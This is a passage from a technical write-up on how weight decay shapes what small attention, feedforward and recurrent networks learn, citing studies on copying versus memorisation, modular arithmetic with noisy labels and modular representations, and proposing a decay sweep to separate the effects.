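The models were tested on sequences with new, arbitrary labels, where only copying works, to find out whether they were copying or memorising. They first learned to copy and later lost the ability as they came to rely on memorisation, while the training loss kept falling. An L2 penalty reduced this decline in copying and may have prevented it, although too strong a penalty brought it back. Applying the penalty to the feedforward layers helped, but applying it only to the attention layers did not.

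*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) studies a minimal model in which weight decay has the opposite effect. The decay applies only to one parameter of the attention head. Once the network has memorised the data well enough, the gradient that increases this parameter becomes weaker than the decay, and copying fades. Without decay, the parameter keeps growing slowly and copying persists.

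The two results are compatible, because decay weakens whichever strategy relies on the penalised weights. Therefore, exempting some parameters from decay, as in the attention experiment, can affect what a network learns.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be, although their network is feedforward and does not process sequences. They trained a two-layer network to add two numbers modulo a prime, using 80% of all pairs and replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones.

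| Decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones, but fails on new pairs |
| 10⁻⁴ | Fits almost all training labels and solves almost all new pairs |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Solves new pairs and ignores the random labels |
| 10⁻³ | Does not converge |

Their explanation also involves a product of three factors. Each hidden unit responds to periodic patterns in the two inputs and the output, and training strengthens each of the three patterns in proportion to the other two. If all three have size a, early training follows

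da/dt = Ca² − μa

where C depends on the data. The pattern grows if a starts above μ/C and dies out if it starts below, so decay sets a threshold that only some units pass.

The networks trained without decay and those trained with a decay of 10⁻⁴ fitted their training data almost equally well but computed different functions, because the data did not determine the answers for new pairs. The attention student received about 50 million different sequences and matched them almost exactly, so decay could change its function much less. Decay could still have changed how the student distributed that function across its units.

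### Penalties and modular students

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, used a recurrent teacher-student test to study modularity, in which each unit represents only one variable. The teacher had two tanh units. The student had 64 rectified linear units, whose activity cannot be negative, and its loss penalized squared activity and squared weights.

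The researchers chose the teacher's inputs to control which combinations of activity its two units produced. The student tended to represent the two units separately when all combinations of extreme values occurred. Removing some of these combinations made student units respond to a mixture of both teacher units. Correlating the teacher's units without removing the extreme combinations had much less effect.

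A simplified version of their linear theory explains why. Suppose two uncorrelated variables range from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes one of them needs a constant of 1 to keep its activity nonnegative, which adds 1² to the average squared activity, so two separate units add 2. If both variables can reach −1 together, a unit that encodes their sum needs a constant of 2, which adds 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the constant can be 1.2, which adds only 1.44, so one mixed unit adds less than two separate units.

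In this theory, the activity penalty produces the modularity, and the strength of the weight penalty does not affect whether it appears. The result is therefore not evidence that weight decay makes recurrent students modular. When Dorrell and colleagues compared networks with and without their constraints, only the constrained ones were modular, but those networks were all feedforward. The recurrent experiment shows that changing the range of the teacher's activity, with the penalties held fixed, can change how a student organises its units.

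### Creating structure or exposing it

Weight decay could have produced the attention student's tidy structure by favouring a few active units and gate rows that separate memory from query. The structure would then be as much evidence about the training procedure as about gated recurrent networks. Alternatively, decay could have removed redundant parts from a student that had already learned the teacher's function, making that function easier to see.

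The second account better fits the evidence on the student's function. The student's polynomial coefficients closely matched the teacher's, and a general preference for small weights contains no information about this particular teacher. Weight decay also cannot explain why the loss for the low-rank teacher fell sharply at 42 units, since that is the number the construction needs.

The first account could still explain the arrangement. Many students with more than 14 active units could compute the same function, and the experiment doesn't show why training reached such a compact one. Weight decay is a confound for any claim that gated recurrent networks naturally find the compact construction.

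### A sweep to separate the two

Researchers could settle the question by repeating the main experiment at several levels of decay, which would have to span a wide range. If the decay step includes the learning rate, the original schedule would affect an idle weight as follows.

| Decay | Share of an idle weight left at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 96% |
| 10⁻³ | 68% |
| 10⁻² | 2% |
| 10⁻¹ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

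Ten seeds at each level would take 50 runs, with the same ten sets of starting weights and training sequences at every level. For each student, the researchers should measure the loss and the polynomial coefficients that describe its function, and count its active units, gate rows and independent memory totals.

If students trained without weight decay also use 14 units, decay is not needed for the compact arrangement. If they use more units but still hold ten independent totals and match the teacher's coefficients, decay only reduces the number of units used. If they fail to match the coefficients, decay helps the student learn the function.

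It would take less compute to start from a student already trained without decay and continue training it with a decay of 10⁻². If the number of active units fell while the outputs stayed the same, decay would have removed redundancy without changing the function. A final stage of training without decay would let the student recover any accuracy it lost as its weights shrank.

The learning rate needs its own sweep at each level of decay. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a feedforward network trained by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay of 0.02 settled at a curvature of about 80, compared with the usual estimate of 99.98. Decay can therefore change the shape of the loss around the weights that training reaches. Changing the learning rate also changes the total decay in AdamW, so researchers should report both.

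The sweep should include LSTMs, because the construction that lets them multiply two numbers relies on large weights. If it shrinks one number by a factor of 100, it has to enlarge the result by a factor of 400. With an L2 penalty of strength 10⁻⁴, a single weight of 400 would add 8 to the loss. AdamW at the same setting would have a much weaker effect if its decay step is multiplied by the learning rate, but only runs without decay can rule out decay as a reason for the LSTM's failure.
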